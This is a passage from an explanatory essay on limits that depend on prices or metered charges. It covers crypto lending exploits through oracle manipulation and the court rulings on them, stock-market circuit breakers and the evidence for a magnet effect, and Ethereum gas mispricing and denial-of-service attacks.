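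Smaller lenders had similar losses that year. On 27 August somebody exploited Moonwell's market for a coin named MAMO, and TRM Labs puts the loss at $8.7 million. YieldBlox lost nearly $11 million to oracle manipulation in February and recovered $7.2 million, according to an article on the site of the crypto exchange MEXC (2026). All the thefts of early 2026 came to more than $137 million, according to the same article, and only about $9 million of that was recovered, so YieldBlox accounted for most of the recovery.

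On 1 April 2026, an attacker withdrew about $285 million from Drift Protocol in about 12 minutes, using a newly created coin instead of an existing one. The attacker had given the coin a market of a few thousand dollars and traded it back and forth to produce a price history near $1, and Drift's oracles treated it as a real asset. TRM Labs blames the loss mainly on the attacker's deception of the people who held Drift's control keys and on a governance change that took effect without a waiting period, rather than on the price. Anyone who controls the list of accepted collateral can defeat a borrowing limit, even if the prices are accurate.

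### Nostra and the average of two prices

In the Mango case, a better oracle would have reported much the same price, because MNGO actually traded at those prices for a few minutes. The failure at Nostra, a lending protocol on the Starknet blockchain, came from the oracle's choice of sources. On 17 September 2026, Nostra announced that one account had borrowed about $3.5 million against Nostra's own coin, NSTR, at a manipulated price.

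*Nostra* (2026), published by Rekt, a website that reports on crypto thefts, collects the findings of several outside researchers. One calculated that the reported price was about 8,306 times the real one, which would make the collateral worth roughly $421. At the reported price, it would have been worth about $3.5 million, the amount Nostra says the account borrowed.

The false price came from a new pool that held very little money and was not where NSTR normally traded. A public price-tracking site appears to have picked up the pool's price, and Nostra's oracle supplier, Pragma, appears to have taken it from that site. Pragma's oracle blended the false price with an accurate one from another source.

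With two sources, an oracle gets the same result from a mean or a median, because the median of two numbers is their average. If one price is right and the other is 16,611 times too high, the result is 8,306 times too high, so the accurate source only halves the error. An oracle that stopped reporting whenever its sources differed by, say, a factor of two would have easily caught this. Stopping has a drawback, since a lender without a price can't liquidate bad loans, but here the two sources differed by a factor of thousands.

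Third-party trackers valued all the NSTR in circulation at about $550,000 that morning, and a single account borrowed more than six times that amount. Even a crude debt ceiling at that value would have prevented most of the loss, although it would have allowed lending against every coin at full value, which is far too generous.

Nostra had some warning. In March 2025 it had suspended borrowing against two other coins after its oracle overstated their value about threefold, and it admitted that it had no fallback price source. Pragma, which supplied the NSTR price feed, says it had told Nostra that the feed was high-risk. If so, Nostra kept lending against NSTR despite that warning. By 23 September Nostra had not published its promised post-mortem, and its lending market was still closed.

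The size of a price error is a poor guide to how much harm it will do. Nostra lent against NSTR at a price thousands of times too high. Aave's price for wstETH was off by less than 3 percent, yet it set off liquidations worth over seven times the sum borrowed from Nostra. A liquidation is not a total loss, since the borrower's debt shrinks too. The smaller error still affected more money because many people had borrowed heavily against wstETH, while hardly anyone used NSTR as collateral. A lender that ranks its price feeds by how far they could be wrong will therefore overlook some of the dangerous ones.

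### Whether using a protocol as written is fraud

If the law treats manipulation as a crime, the risk of prison helps deter it. The Mango prosecution was the first US criminal case over the manipulation of crypto prices. In 2024 a Manhattan jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities market manipulation and wire fraud, which for a time seemed to establish that such manipulation was a crime.

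On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three of Eisenberg's convictions. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports that he vacated the two commodities convictions, leaving prosecutors to decide whether to bring those charges again, and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud. The commodities counts failed over venue, because Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico and the judge found too little connection to Manhattan. The judge decided the wire fraud count on its merits.

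Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, which is a false statement that matters to the victim's decision. Prosecutors argued that Eisenberg made two when he pressed Mango's "borrow" button, implying that he would repay and that his collateral was valuable.

DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* quotes the judge's answers. Mango had no terms of service, and he saw no evidence that its borrow function obliged anyone to repay. He said the button could just as well have been labelled "access collateral". The platform measured the collateral's value automatically, so in his view Eisenberg "didn't represent anything untrue".

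The second answer applies well beyond Mango. If a loan applicant lies to a bank about what a house is worth, the bank has a false statement to show a court. A lending protocol takes the price from its oracle instead, so a borrower who has distorted that price has made no statement to the lender. On this reasoning, replacing a person's declaration with an automated measurement removes a legal deterrent along with the opportunity to lie.

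Prosecutors appealed, and in a filing of 22 December 2025 they argued that the judge had "ignored critical evidence". They wrote that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide confirmed this. The guide told borrowers that they had to pay interest and keep their accounts above a minimum level of health until they repaid. The prosecutors added that fraud does not require a written contract, and that courts routinely uphold convictions for false promises made outside one.

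The user guide is their best point, because it contradicts the finding that borrowing came with no obligations. The strength of this point depends on whether a rule that an account must stay above a certain level is a promise by the borrower or only a description of when the software will start to liquidate. If it is only a description, a borrower who walks away has accepted the stated consequence and broken no promise.

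The prosecutors also compared Mango's program with the software that banks use to approve loans. Deceiving a bank is not lawful just because a computer makes the decision. People also controlled Mango's program. They could change or pause it, and did so after the exploit. The comparison is a good argument against the idea that a victim must be human. It is weaker against the judge's actual reasoning, because people applying for a bank loan usually make statements about themselves that the bank's software relies on.

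The ruling is narrower than the "code is law" view that whatever a blockchain program permits is allowed. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), the judge considered Mango's functions relevant only to conduct on Mango. He judged the purchases of MNGO on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market. People who trade there have not agreed to Mango's code, so what it permits is no defence against a charge of deceiving them.

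Market manipulation is therefore the more natural charge, because it depends on creating an artificial price and requires no promise to the lender. In its civil complaint, the CFTC charged manipulation, alleging that Eisenberg bought MNGO to give a false impression of demand. It also alleged that he opened an account at one of the exchanges under a false name, which would be a false statement of the traditional kind, but made to the exchange rather than to Mango. A manipulation charge of this type requires a regulated product, so the CFTC had to argue that Mango's contracts were swaps, and the SEC had to argue that MNGO was a security.

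A second Manhattan judge has since reasoned much as Subramanian did. Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two brothers who ran Ethereum validators, made about $25 million in 12 seconds in April 2023 at the expense of automated trading programs. They exploited a flaw in MEV-Boost, software that helps to assemble Ethereum's blocks, and changed the order of trades that the programs had relied on, without manipulating an oracle. Their trial ended in November 2025 with a deadlocked jury.

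DL News' *Court dispatch* describes a hearing early in 2026 at which the defence argued that Ethereum and MEV-Boost, like Mango, had no terms of service. Judge Jessica Clarke asked whether the penalty that Ethereum had charged the brothers for submitting an invalid signature operated like a rule. Their lawyer replied that it was merely a "disincentive". If that is right, a penalty written into a protocol only sets the price of an action, and someone who gains more than the penalty may pay it and go ahead.

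The prosecutors thought the case was very different from Eisenberg's. MEV-Boost's specifications described the software as designed to keep validators from modifying blocks, and its makers fixed the flaw within a day, so nobody could claim that it was meant to work that way. The prosecutors also argued that nearly every step had served to trick the trading programs, regardless of the terms of service.

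On 16 November 2026 Clarke acquitted the brothers. According to Toon's *Code is Law* (2026), she accepted that they "may have frustrated the spirit" of the software's design but found no material misrepresentation. She described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment", without terms of use or the safeguards of regulated markets, and compared the case with Eisenberg's. She did not decide whether the conduct was moral, or whether it broke laws the prosecutors had not invoked.

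Defenders of the brothers had worried about how a conviction would affect other people who run validators. Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a think tank that argues for open blockchain networks, feared that it would let the government "impose its own code of conduct" on them. This is a serious objection to prosecuting people for violating a purpose that no rule states, but it does little to help the people who deposited money with Mango, most of whom had no part in choosing its settings.

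A similar defence failed in 2026, when a Manhattan jury took about two hours to convict a cybersecurity consultant of fraud and money laundering over the theft of more than $53 million from the exchange Uranium Finance (Law360, *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*). He had told the judge that he did nothing malicious with the exchange's code (Law360, *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears*). The case did not involve a manipulated price, but the verdict, like that of Eisenberg's jurors in 2024, suggests that jurors find the argument less persuasive than judges do. A potential manipulator would therefore risk arrest, a trial and perhaps a conviction, even with a good chance of winning in the end.

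### What the loss statistics count

TRM Labs recorded 32 price-manipulation exploits in 2026 up to the Tectonic attack at the end of August. That count, which predates the Nostra attack, was already higher than in any earlier full year. Such exploits now make up about one in eight crypto hacks, up from one in 17 in 2022, but their share of the money stolen has stayed flat.

If price manipulation has roughly doubled its share of incidents but not of losses, the average case now takes about half as much money, relative to the average hack, as it did in 2022. Part of that fall may reflect one exceptional loss in 2022, the Mango exploit, which TRM Labs still ranks as one of the two largest cases on record.

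Another set of figures seems to show the opposite trend. Chowdhary (2026), in *Flash loan attackers are ditching oracle manipulation for protocol logic exploits*, reports on a study by Tim Hall and Remo Stieger in the *Journal of Financial Crime*. They identified 72 flash loan attacks between February 2020 and July 2024, with losses of $1.211 billion, and divided them into attacks on price feeds and attacks on flaws in a protocol's logic. Attacks on price feeds accounted for 72 percent of the losses up to January 2022 and 45 percent after that.

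The two findings are compatible because Hall and Stieger measure dollars, while TRM Labs reports a rising share of incidents. TRM Labs finds no rise in dollars either. Hall and Stieger's study also ends in July 2024, two years before the record that TRM Labs describes.

Hall and Stieger's comparison covers only attacks that used flash loans, which accounted for 18 percent of the $6.568 billion they found was stolen from DeFi platforms in those years. The Mango price took up to half an hour to rise, far longer than a flash loan lasts, so the comparison excludes that kind of manipulation. It would also have excluded Tectonic's if the study had run to 2026. Nostra's attacker did not use a flash loan either.

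Both trends could have the same cause. As more lenders adopted time-averaged prices, attackers with flash loans would have had to look for flaws elsewhere, while those with their own money and a thinly traded coin could continue as before. This is plausible, but testing it would require a count of attacks by the type of oracle each victim used, which neither set of figures provides.

Chowdhary concludes that most losses now come from faulty logic, which better price feeds can't fix. The data are too narrow to support this, since they cover only flash loans up to mid-2024. Even in those data, price feeds accounted for nearly half of the later losses.

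Hall and Stieger call flash loan attacks a significant threat but "not existential", partly because losses exceeded 0.5 percent of the value borrowed through flash loans in only one six-month period. This percentage makes the danger look small because lenders can lend the same money repeatedly, and each loan adds to the total borrowed. Depositors in the attacked protocol usually bear the losses, and for them the relevant comparison is with the amount they had deposited.

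Shares of dollar losses also depend heavily on a few events. In the study, attacks of $10 million or more caused over 88 percent of the losses, and one attack that abused a protocol's voting system caused $181 million, or about 15 percent. In TRM Labs' data, the classification of one case can matter even more. Its list of the largest price manipulations must exclude Drift, because it ranks Tectonic third and Drift's loss was almost four times as large. Drift's $285 million equals 29 percent of the $972 million that TRM Labs counted as stolen in all hacks in the first half of 2026. An analyst who attributed the Drift loss to the invented coin rather than to the deceived keyholders would report a sharp rise in the money lost to price manipulation.

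## Trading halts triggered by price movements

Stock and futures exchanges also base safety limits on market prices. Lending protocols use a price to calculate an allowance, whereas an exchange treats a large or sudden price change as a sign of trouble and halts or restricts trading once the change reaches a set size.

These rules should prevent disorderly trading, in which people sell in panic, buyers withdraw and prices no longer reflect what companies are worth. Disorder is hard to recognise as it happens, but anyone can see that an index has fallen 7 percent since the previous day's close.

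### What sets off a halt

A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all stocks when a stock index moves too far. The United States introduced one in 1988, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by more than 20 percent on 19 October 1987. The current version uses the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. A fall of 7 or 13 percent from the previous day's close halts trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes after 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*).

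A price limit restricts the price of a single stock without stopping trade. On the Shenzhen Stock Exchange between 2012 and 2015, an ordinary stock could trade only within 10 percent of its previous close. *Daily Price Limits and Destructive Market Behavior* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2017) cites a count showing that 41 of 58 major countries have used price limits of some kind.

A volatility interruption replaces normal trading in a single stock with a short auction. In London the auction lasts five minutes, during which the exchange collects orders, and it then executes them together at one price. According to *Catching a falling knife*, a study by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, trading on other British venues largely stops during the auction. Conditions return to normal fairly quickly afterwards.

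*Breaking news* (Winkelmann and Yao, 2026) lists the fast-acting trading halts that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange applied in July 2024 to its main S&P 500 futures, contracts on the future value of the index. A move of 1.5 index points within a millisecond stopped trading for five seconds. The index was at about 5,500 that month, so the move was roughly 0.03 percent.

The price readings behind these rules are usually accurate, but a price move is an unreliable sign of disorder. Winkelmann and Yao point out that a fall fully justified by bad news trips a breaker just as a panic does. In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the American breaker halted trading four times in ten days. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that Hui Chen, a co-author of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" in the data as the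 index neared the trigger. Chen thought the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

The market-wide circuit breaker first halted trading on 27 October 1997, when its limits were still set in index points. By 2:36 p.m. the Dow had fallen 350 points, which was only 4.54 percent, and trading stopped for half an hour. When it resumed, prices fell rapidly to the second limit, at 550 points, and the market closed early. A limit in points gets stricter in percentage terms as the index rises, much as inflation tightened the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash. Regulators later changed the limits to percentages and made them much wider.

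### Why a limit might attract the price

The rapid fall after the 1997 halt fits an old suspicion that prices move faster towards a limit when it is near because of the limit itself. Economists call this the magnet effect. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, gave the effect a theoretical basis by showing that a circuit breaker can lead people to trade earlier than they otherwise would.

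A fund that has to sell 1,000 shares today would normally sell half in the morning and half in the afternoon to avoid depressing the price. If the index is already down 6 percent and trading stops at 7, the fund may not be able to sell in the afternoon, so it sells everything now and accepts a worse price. If many funds do the same, they push the index down the last percentage point and trigger the halt.

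Subrahmanyam also considers a smaller market that halts together with the main one. Some traders move to the smaller market, and prices then vary less on the main market and more on the smaller one. An exchange that looked only at its own prices could therefore conclude that its circuit breaker had calmed trading when some of the volatility had moved to the smaller market.

Chen, Petukhov and Wang get a magnet effect even though nobody in their model has a fixed amount to sell. Two groups of investors trade a stock that pays one dividend at the end of the period, and they disagree about how fast the dividend is growing. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more stock. Without a breaker, the price lies between the two groups' valuations, and the wealthier group has more influence on it. With a breaker, the stock market closes until the end of the period if the price falls to

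(1 − α)S₀,

where S₀ is the opening price and α is the largest permitted fall.

Optimistic investors who have borrowed to buy stock can normally protect themselves by selling as the price drops. Once the market has closed they can't sell, and a bad enough dividend would leave them unable to repay. They therefore have to sell shares to pessimistic investors and be out of debt by the time the market closes. The price at closure has to be low enough for the pessimists to accept those shares, even if they hold only a small part of total wealth.

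For example, suppose the optimists value the stock at $100, the pessimists value it at $90, and the pessimists own a tenth of the wealth. The price would normally be about $99, but it has to be $90 when the circuit breaker halts trading. If the pessimists owned half the wealth, the normal price would be about $95, so the drop would be about $5. The circuit breaker therefore distorts prices most when pessimists own little of the wealth.

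The optimists anticipate this and start selling before the price reaches the limit. Their selling raises volatility and makes the price more likely to reach the limit than it would be without a breaker. A tight breaker makes days with a very wide gap between the highest and lowest price rarer, since trading stops before the price can go further, but it makes days with a moderately wide gap more common.

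In the published version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) find that a circuit breaker can make investors better or worse off overall, depending on whether they trade mainly to share risk, which a halt prevents, or mainly out of irrational speculation.

The model also implies that past prices can mislead a regulator choosing a limit. If no circuit breaker existed at the time, those prices will understate how often the market would hit a 5 percent limit, because nobody was hurrying to sell before a halt.

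### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker after the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese stocks, fell 45 percent between June and August 2015. The rule took effect on 1 January 2016. If the index moved 5 percent from the previous close, up or down, trading halted for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed the market for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index was down 5 percent at 1:12 p.m. The loss reached 7 percent at 1:33, less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January the index fell 5 percent in the first 12 minutes of trading, and the market closed for the day at 9:58 a.m., about a minute after the first halt ended. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker the next day.

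The two levels, 5 and 7 percent, were so close that anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry. The first two American levels are six percentage points apart, and reaching the second brings only another 15-minute pause. Still, a market falling fast enough to lose 5 percent might lose 7 percent under any rules.

Jian, Zhu and colleagues tried to isolate the breaker's effect in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. They examined CSI 300 futures over 624 one-minute intervals from those four days, excluding everything after the first halt on each of the two days with halts. As the index approached the 5 percent trigger, the futures price became no more likely to fall in the next minute. Even very close to the trigger, it fell in only about half the intervals. Ordinary volatility didn't rise significantly either.

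However, jumps, which are sudden moves too large for current volatility to explain, became more likely. Each percentage point the index moved towards the trigger raised the chance of a jump in a given minute by about 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 1.6 percent. In a control period without a breaker, the index also moved far enough to have tripped one, but its distance from the trigger level had no significant effect on jumps. Before the halts, demand for immediate trades rose while the supply of standing offers hardly changed, as one would expect if people were rushing to trade.

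The study is careful but uses very little data. The main futures contract had only ten jumps in the four days. Only one of the two other contracts studied showed a significant effect. The argument also depends on the authors' judgement that no major economic news arrived that week.

Wong, Kong and Li (2020), in *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, found the magnet effect in returns on the index and on individual stocks. Their most interesting evidence comes from a small group of stocks that rose to their own daily price ceilings while the rest of the market collapsed. By one measure, the pull of the ceiling was six times as strong when the index was about 3 percent from the market-wide trigger. The prospect of a halt could make people hurry to buy, whereas a general panic wouldn't. The sixfold figure is fragile, though, because it comes from so few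 stocks.

A study that defends the Chinese breaker found no magnet effect between the 5 and 7 percent thresholds. In minute-by-minute data for the whole of 2015, the CSI 300 had no significant tendency to keep moving towards 7 percent once it had passed 5. But China had no market-wide breaker in 2015, so nobody was trying to trade ahead of one, and the test could not have detected a magnet effect. At most, the study shows that large moves did not usually cause further moves in the same direction under the old rules.

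The same study argues that the 5 percent level was hard to reach, because the index spent only 1,767 of about 60,000 trading minutes beyond it. But those minutes came in 33 separate stretches, and with a breaker in force, the first stretch on any day would have halted the market. The Chinese exchanges had used data from 2015 to design and test the breaker. If the model of Chen, Petukhov and Wang is right, this method would have led the exchanges to expect too few halts.

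### Evidence from other markets

Researchers can also look for a magnet effect on days when the market comes near a trigger without reaching it, which gives them far more data. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues did this using trades in the main S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports that volatility and trading volume rose as the index approached the trigger, and that sharp falls became more likely. Volatility also rose more steeply near the trigger, as the model predicts. These patterns are hard to attribute to the breaker, because only the worst days get that close, and a day when the index is down 6 percent will be turbulent with or without a breaker.

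*Can price limits help when the price is falling?* (Wong, Liu and Zeng, 2009) examined price limits on single stocks, using records of individual transactions on the Shanghai Stock Exchange. When a stock was about to hit a limit, its price moved towards the limit faster and varied more, and trading became more intense. Near the lower limit, however, there was less trading than usual, trades were smaller, and the gap between the prices that buyers offered and sellers asked was wider. This looks more like a shortage of buyers than a rush of completed sales. Wong, Liu and Zeng suggest that small investors were selling in panic while more strategic traders held back. After a stock hit the lower limit, its price tended to recover.

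The strongest evidence against a magnet effect comes from Europe. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 volatility interruptions on two major venues. Trading activity, volatility and the aggressiveness of orders all gradually declined as the price approached the trigger. Before interruptions triggered by falling prices, the price began to reverse. The results were similar whether or not the venue had disclosed the trigger. Traders can't rush to trade ahead of a limit whose position they don't know, so if anticipation caused a magnet effect, the results should have differed with disclosure.

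The FCA's study of London, as quoted by Markets Media, finds that trading volume rises and volatility increases significantly just before a halt is triggered. This doesn't establish a magnet effect, because a price has to move sharply to trigger a halt. But it shows that the slowdown in Clapham's sample is not universal, even among European markets with similar rules.

### Why the studies disagree

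Much of the disagreement may come from differences in how severely halts affect investors. In the theory, investors rush to trade because they fear a halt will stop them. A Chinese investor who hadn't sold by 9:58 on 7 January had to wait until the next day, whereas a London investor waits five minutes and can place an order in the auction meanwhile. The FCA found that large volumes trade in that auction. A long closure should therefore produce a much stronger magnet effect than a short interruption, which fits the Chinese and European results. Clapham objects that even a few minutes matter in markets where computers trade within fractions of a second. That is true for firms that trade at that speed, but a pension fund with shares to sell can usually wait.

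The type of trader might matter too. The FCA found that high-frequency trading firms, as a group, bought while prices were falling before a halt, which would have slowed the fall. But Clapham found no magnet effect at any level of high-frequency trading, so these firms' presence can't be the whole explanation.

Researchers also test for different things. Jian and colleagues found the magnet effect only in jumps, and would have rejected it if they had looked only at the direction of prices and at ordinary volatility, as many earlier studies did. Two groups could therefore analyze the same four days correctly and still reach opposite conclusions.

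Market-wide halts are rare, and the British government review *Stock market circuit breakers* considered them too infrequent to test reliably whether they work. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that researchers have therefore turned to theoretical models, which have also produced mixed results. With so few halts, nobody can say with confidence how prices would have moved on the same day without a breaker.

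Winkelmann and Yao partly got around this problem by studying short halts in S&P 500 futures that followed scheduled announcements of American inflation figures between 2020 and 2025. They used all the announcements to estimate how far each one should have moved the price, then compared that estimate with where the price settled. The two usually matched when trading was not halted, but after a halt the price more often settled at the wrong level, usually because it had moved too far.

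This is better evidence than a comparison of calm and turbulent days, because it accounts for the news. It still doesn't prove that the halts made prices overshoot. An unusually strong reaction is more likely to trip a breaker, so some of the overshooting may have come first and caused the halts.

A magnet effect seems likely when a halt is long and its trigger is close and well known. There is little reason to expect a strong one before a five-minute auction.

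### Choosing a different trigger

If traders react to a fixed price level, an exchange could base its halts on something else. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds, in a mathematical model, that a halt tied to a set level of volatility reduces the pull that a price limit creates. Hui Chen told Vereckey that regulators should look for more direct evidence of disorderly trading. If they use a price limit, he would make it wider in naturally more volatile markets, such as China's.

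Direct evidence is also hard to interpret. *Circuit breakers and market runs* models traders who sell early because they fear they will need cash later, when selling may be harder. A halt would prevent this wasteful early selling, but it would also stop people who need cash now from selling, and a regulator may be unable to tell the two groups apart. In the model, the best breaker is therefore loose when traders are more likely to be selling because they need cash now, and tighter when they are more likely to be selling because they fear needing it later. The regulator has to estimate those probabilities in advance, which makes the rule harder to set and explain than one that halts trading after a 7 percent fall.

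### Large investors and the upper price limit

The traders described so far were trying to avoid a halt, but traders can also profit by deliberately pushing a price to its limit. Chinese news media often discussed one such strategy, in which speculators drove a stock up to its daily limit and sold it the next day.

The strategy depends on a price limit hiding how far a stock would otherwise have risen. Suppose good news about a company justifies a rise of 8 percent, but nobody knows the exact figure. If the stock closes up 8 percent, investors will take that as the market's estimate. If speculators buy enough to push the closing price up to the 10 percent limit, other investors may think it would have risen further without the limit. Some will then pay even more the next morning, and the speculators can sell to them.

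Chen, Gao and colleagues looked for this pattern in account records from the Shenzhen exchange for 2012 to 2015, when ordinary stocks closed at the upper limit 21,005 times. They separated institutions from individuals and divided the individuals into five groups by how much stock they had held the year before. The group with the largest holdings, over 10 million yuan, bought on average 0.69 percent of a stock's tradable shares on the day it hit the limit and sold 0.51 percent the next day. Individuals with less than 5 million yuan did the opposite.

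Prices behaved as the strategy requires. In a wider sample that included Shanghai, stocks that closed at the upper limit opened 2.44 percent higher the next morning, adjusted for the returns of similar stocks. Stocks that had risen between 9 and 10 percent without reaching the limit opened 0.51 percent lower. The stocks that reached the limit later lost their gain, and after 120 trading days they were on average 1.21 percent below their price on the limit day. The more the large investors had bought on that day, the more the price later fell. On ordinary days their purchases predicted higher returns, so they weren't simply bad at choosing stocks.

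Large investors might produce the same patterns without a limit, by buying any stock that has risen sharply and expecting less experienced people to chase it. To test this, the study used 119 stocks that the exchange moved from a 10 percent limit to a 5 percent one because the companies had reported two years of losses or had very low net assets. Investors could tell from a company's earnings two or three months ahead that the change was coming, so the official announcement brought a tighter limit but little new information.

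Before the price limit on these stocks was tightened to 5 percent, large investors bought them on days when they rose more than 5 percent, and bought slightly more the next day. Afterwards, they bought on days when a stock hit the new limit and sold the next day. The later fall in price between the 11th and 120th trading days also grew by about 17 percentage points. Rises of more than 4 percent became more frequent, although a tighter limit should have calmed these stocks.

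The two sets of days are not quite alike, because a 5 percent rise under the new limit may reflect news that would have produced an 8 percent rise under the old one. Such news could explain why prices kept rising the next morning, but not why they later fell so far or why large investors switched from buying to selling, so the limit itself is the more convincing explanation.

Large investors showed no similar pattern at the lower limit. They sold on the day a stock hit it and sold a little more the next day. The reverse strategy would have required them to sell borrowed shares and buy them back later, which was difficult and costly in China at the time.

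These findings make the evidence for the magnet effect harder to interpret. *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* (2017), a summary of the study, argues that purchases by large investors speed up the rise towards the upper limit. A price may therefore accelerate towards the limit because some investors want it to get there, rather than because they fear being unable to trade. A price chart alone can't separate these motives. The strategy should work less well where a halt leads to an auction, because the auction can set a new price within minutes and leaves no hidden demand for investors to guess at overnight.

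The study does not show that any particular investor broke the law. It combined accounts into groups and did not aim to identify manipulators. Chen, Gao and colleagues stress that the strategy needs no conspiracy. Everyone can see a large rise during the day, so speculators who have never met can each decide to push the same stock the rest of the way. The researchers mention that the strategy has appeared in "some market enforcement cases", but they don't describe one. Because buying a rising stock is legal, an authority would presumably have to show why someone bought to prove such a case, as prosecutors do when a customer splits up cash deposits.

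None of the studies of market-wide halts discussed above identifies anyone who set one off on purpose. Moving a whole index takes far more money than moving one stock, though a single firm has done it by accident. On 16 August 2013, a faulty trading program at Everbright Securities, a large Chinese broker, placed buy orders worth 23.4 billion yuan, and Shanghai's main index rose by as much as 5.96 percent within a minute. The mistake helped start China's discussion about introducing a circuit breaker.

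## Limits on metered work: gas, processor time and text tokens

Unlike lending limits and trading halts, which depend on market prices, limits on computing work usually depend on charges that an engineer sets in advance. A meter adds up the charges for each operation a program runs, and the system refuses further work once the total reaches the limit. Nobody can change these charges by trading, but the charges for some operations may be far too low, and an adversary can fill a program with those operations.

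Suppose operation i has a posted charge gᵢ but really takes time tᵢ. The limit L applies to the sum of the charges, while the machine has to do the real work. The longest that a program can keep the machine busy is therefore

L × the largest value of tᵢ/gᵢ.

If almost every operation takes one microsecond per unit charged, a limit of a million units usually allows one second of work. But if even one operation takes 100 microseconds per unit, an adversary can repeat it to get 100 seconds of work within the same limit.

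### Ethereum's gas limit

Every computer that validates Ethereum's blocks has to run the programs in them, so one slow program can delay the whole network. Ethereum measures each program's work in a unit called gas. *Broken Metre*, by Perez and Livshits, describes a short program that multiplies two numbers and stores the result. Loading three numbers uses 3 gas each, multiplying uses 5 and storing uses 20,000, which adds up to 20,014. Every transaction also uses a base amount of 21,000, so the total is 41,014.

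The sender pays for this gas in ether, at a price per unit that the sender chooses. A separate cap, which was 10 million when Perez and Livshits wrote in early 2020, limits the total gas in a block. A fall in the value of ether may make it cheaper to fill a block with slow programs, but it doesn't change the cap.

In September 2016 an attacker flooded the Ethereum network with calls to an instruction that looks up the size of another program's code. Each call used only 20 gas but made every computer on the network read from its disk. Wilcke (2016), in *The Ethereum network is currently undergoing a DoS attack*, reported roughly 50,000 such calls per block. (DoS, or denial of service, means overloading a system so that others can't use it.) Together the calls used about a million gas, which was within the block's limit. Some blocks took 20 to 60 seconds to validate, according to Buterin (2016),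 in *Transaction spam attack*, and block production slowed by a factor of two to three but never stopped.

The quickest remedy was to lower the limit for everyone. Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, asked users and miners, who produced the blocks at the time, to vote the limit down to 1.5 million gas, about a third of its previous level. The lower limit cut the longest possible validation time by a similar factor but left less room for ordinary transactions. In October, after further attacks, the Ethereum Foundation (2016) recommended a temporary limit of 500,000, enough for only 12 copies of the multiplication program.

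The lasting remedy was to correct the charges. A change to the protocol that month, known as EIP-150, raised the charge for the code-size lookup from 20 gas to 700, which reduced the number of lookups that fit in a block of 1.5 million gas from 75,000 to about 2,100. Attackers had also used an instruction that deletes a program, which had no gas charge and could create a new account as a side effect. EIP-150 set its charge at 5,000 gas, plus the normal charge for any account it created. The attackers' existing empty accounts still took up space on every computer on the network, and the Foundation planned a second change to the protocol to remove them.

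Charges of this kind can also become too low without an attack. A computer finds an account by searching a tree of records. One search took eight or nine database lookups, each of which could need several disk operations (Ethereum Foundation, 2021). The tree grows with the number of accounts, so each search takes more work. ChainSecurity points out that fixed charges are simple but don't rise with this work. Ethereum's gas limit therefore became looser as its records grew, unlike the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash, which inflation made stricter.

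### The *Broken Metre* experiment

Perez and Livshits looked for the mispricing that remained after 2016. They replayed two and a half months of transactions from 2018 and timed individual instructions. Division used the same amount of gas as multiplication but took about five times as long. Raising a number to a power used, on average, ten times as much gas as division but ran 40 percent faster.

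They also compared gas with the resources that transactions used in two samples of 100,000 blocks, one from some months before EIP-150 and one from shortly after it. The correlation between gas and storage rose from 0.775 to 0.907, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the correlation with memory rose from 0.545 to 0.755. The correlation with processor time stayed at about 0.5, so gas was still a poor predictor of how long a program would occupy the processor.

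Perez and Livshits used an automated search to look for slow programs. An average transaction ran at about 20 million gas per second on their machine, so a full block would take half a second. The slowest block the search produced used 9.9 million gas, just under the limit, and took 93 seconds. The network added a block about every 13 seconds, so a computer processing this one would have fallen seven blocks behind.

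The slowdown depended on the software and hardware. Geth, the most widely used program for running an Ethereum computer, took 76 seconds to process a similar workload, and Parity, a competing program, took 47. On a more powerful server, Parity took 18. Because the gas charge is the same however long a machine takes to do the work, the people with the slowest machines lose the protection first. Perez and Livshits could not tell how many such machines the network had, so the experiment does not show how badly a real attack would have disrupted it.

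They estimated that slowing ordinary machines until they fell behind the chain would cost less than a dollar per block. A miner who gained a few seconds' head start on competitors, or a speculator betting on a fall in ether, might gain much more. They reported the flaw privately to the Ethereum Foundation in October 2019 and received a $5,000 reward. Geth's developers had an improved version that read stored data faster and finished the same workload in 3.3 seconds. This repair reduced the real work and left the charges unchanged. Raising charges had not been enough, since the slow programs relied mainly on instructions whose charges Ethereum had already raised.

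A single total also assumes that programs use different resources in fairly stable proportions. *EVM Workloads in the Wild* (Heimbach and Babel, 2026) examined this using 3,000 blocks a day throughout 2025 from Ethereum and Base, a chain that runs the same kind of programs. Writing to storage accounted for 34.9 percent of the gas that programs used on Ethereum. On Base, the largest shares went to reading from storage, at 29.2 percent, and computation, at 24.3 percent. Ethereum also doubled its gas limit during the year, and its mix shifted towards computation. Doubling L doubles the longest possible validation time unless software or hardware improves enough to compensate.

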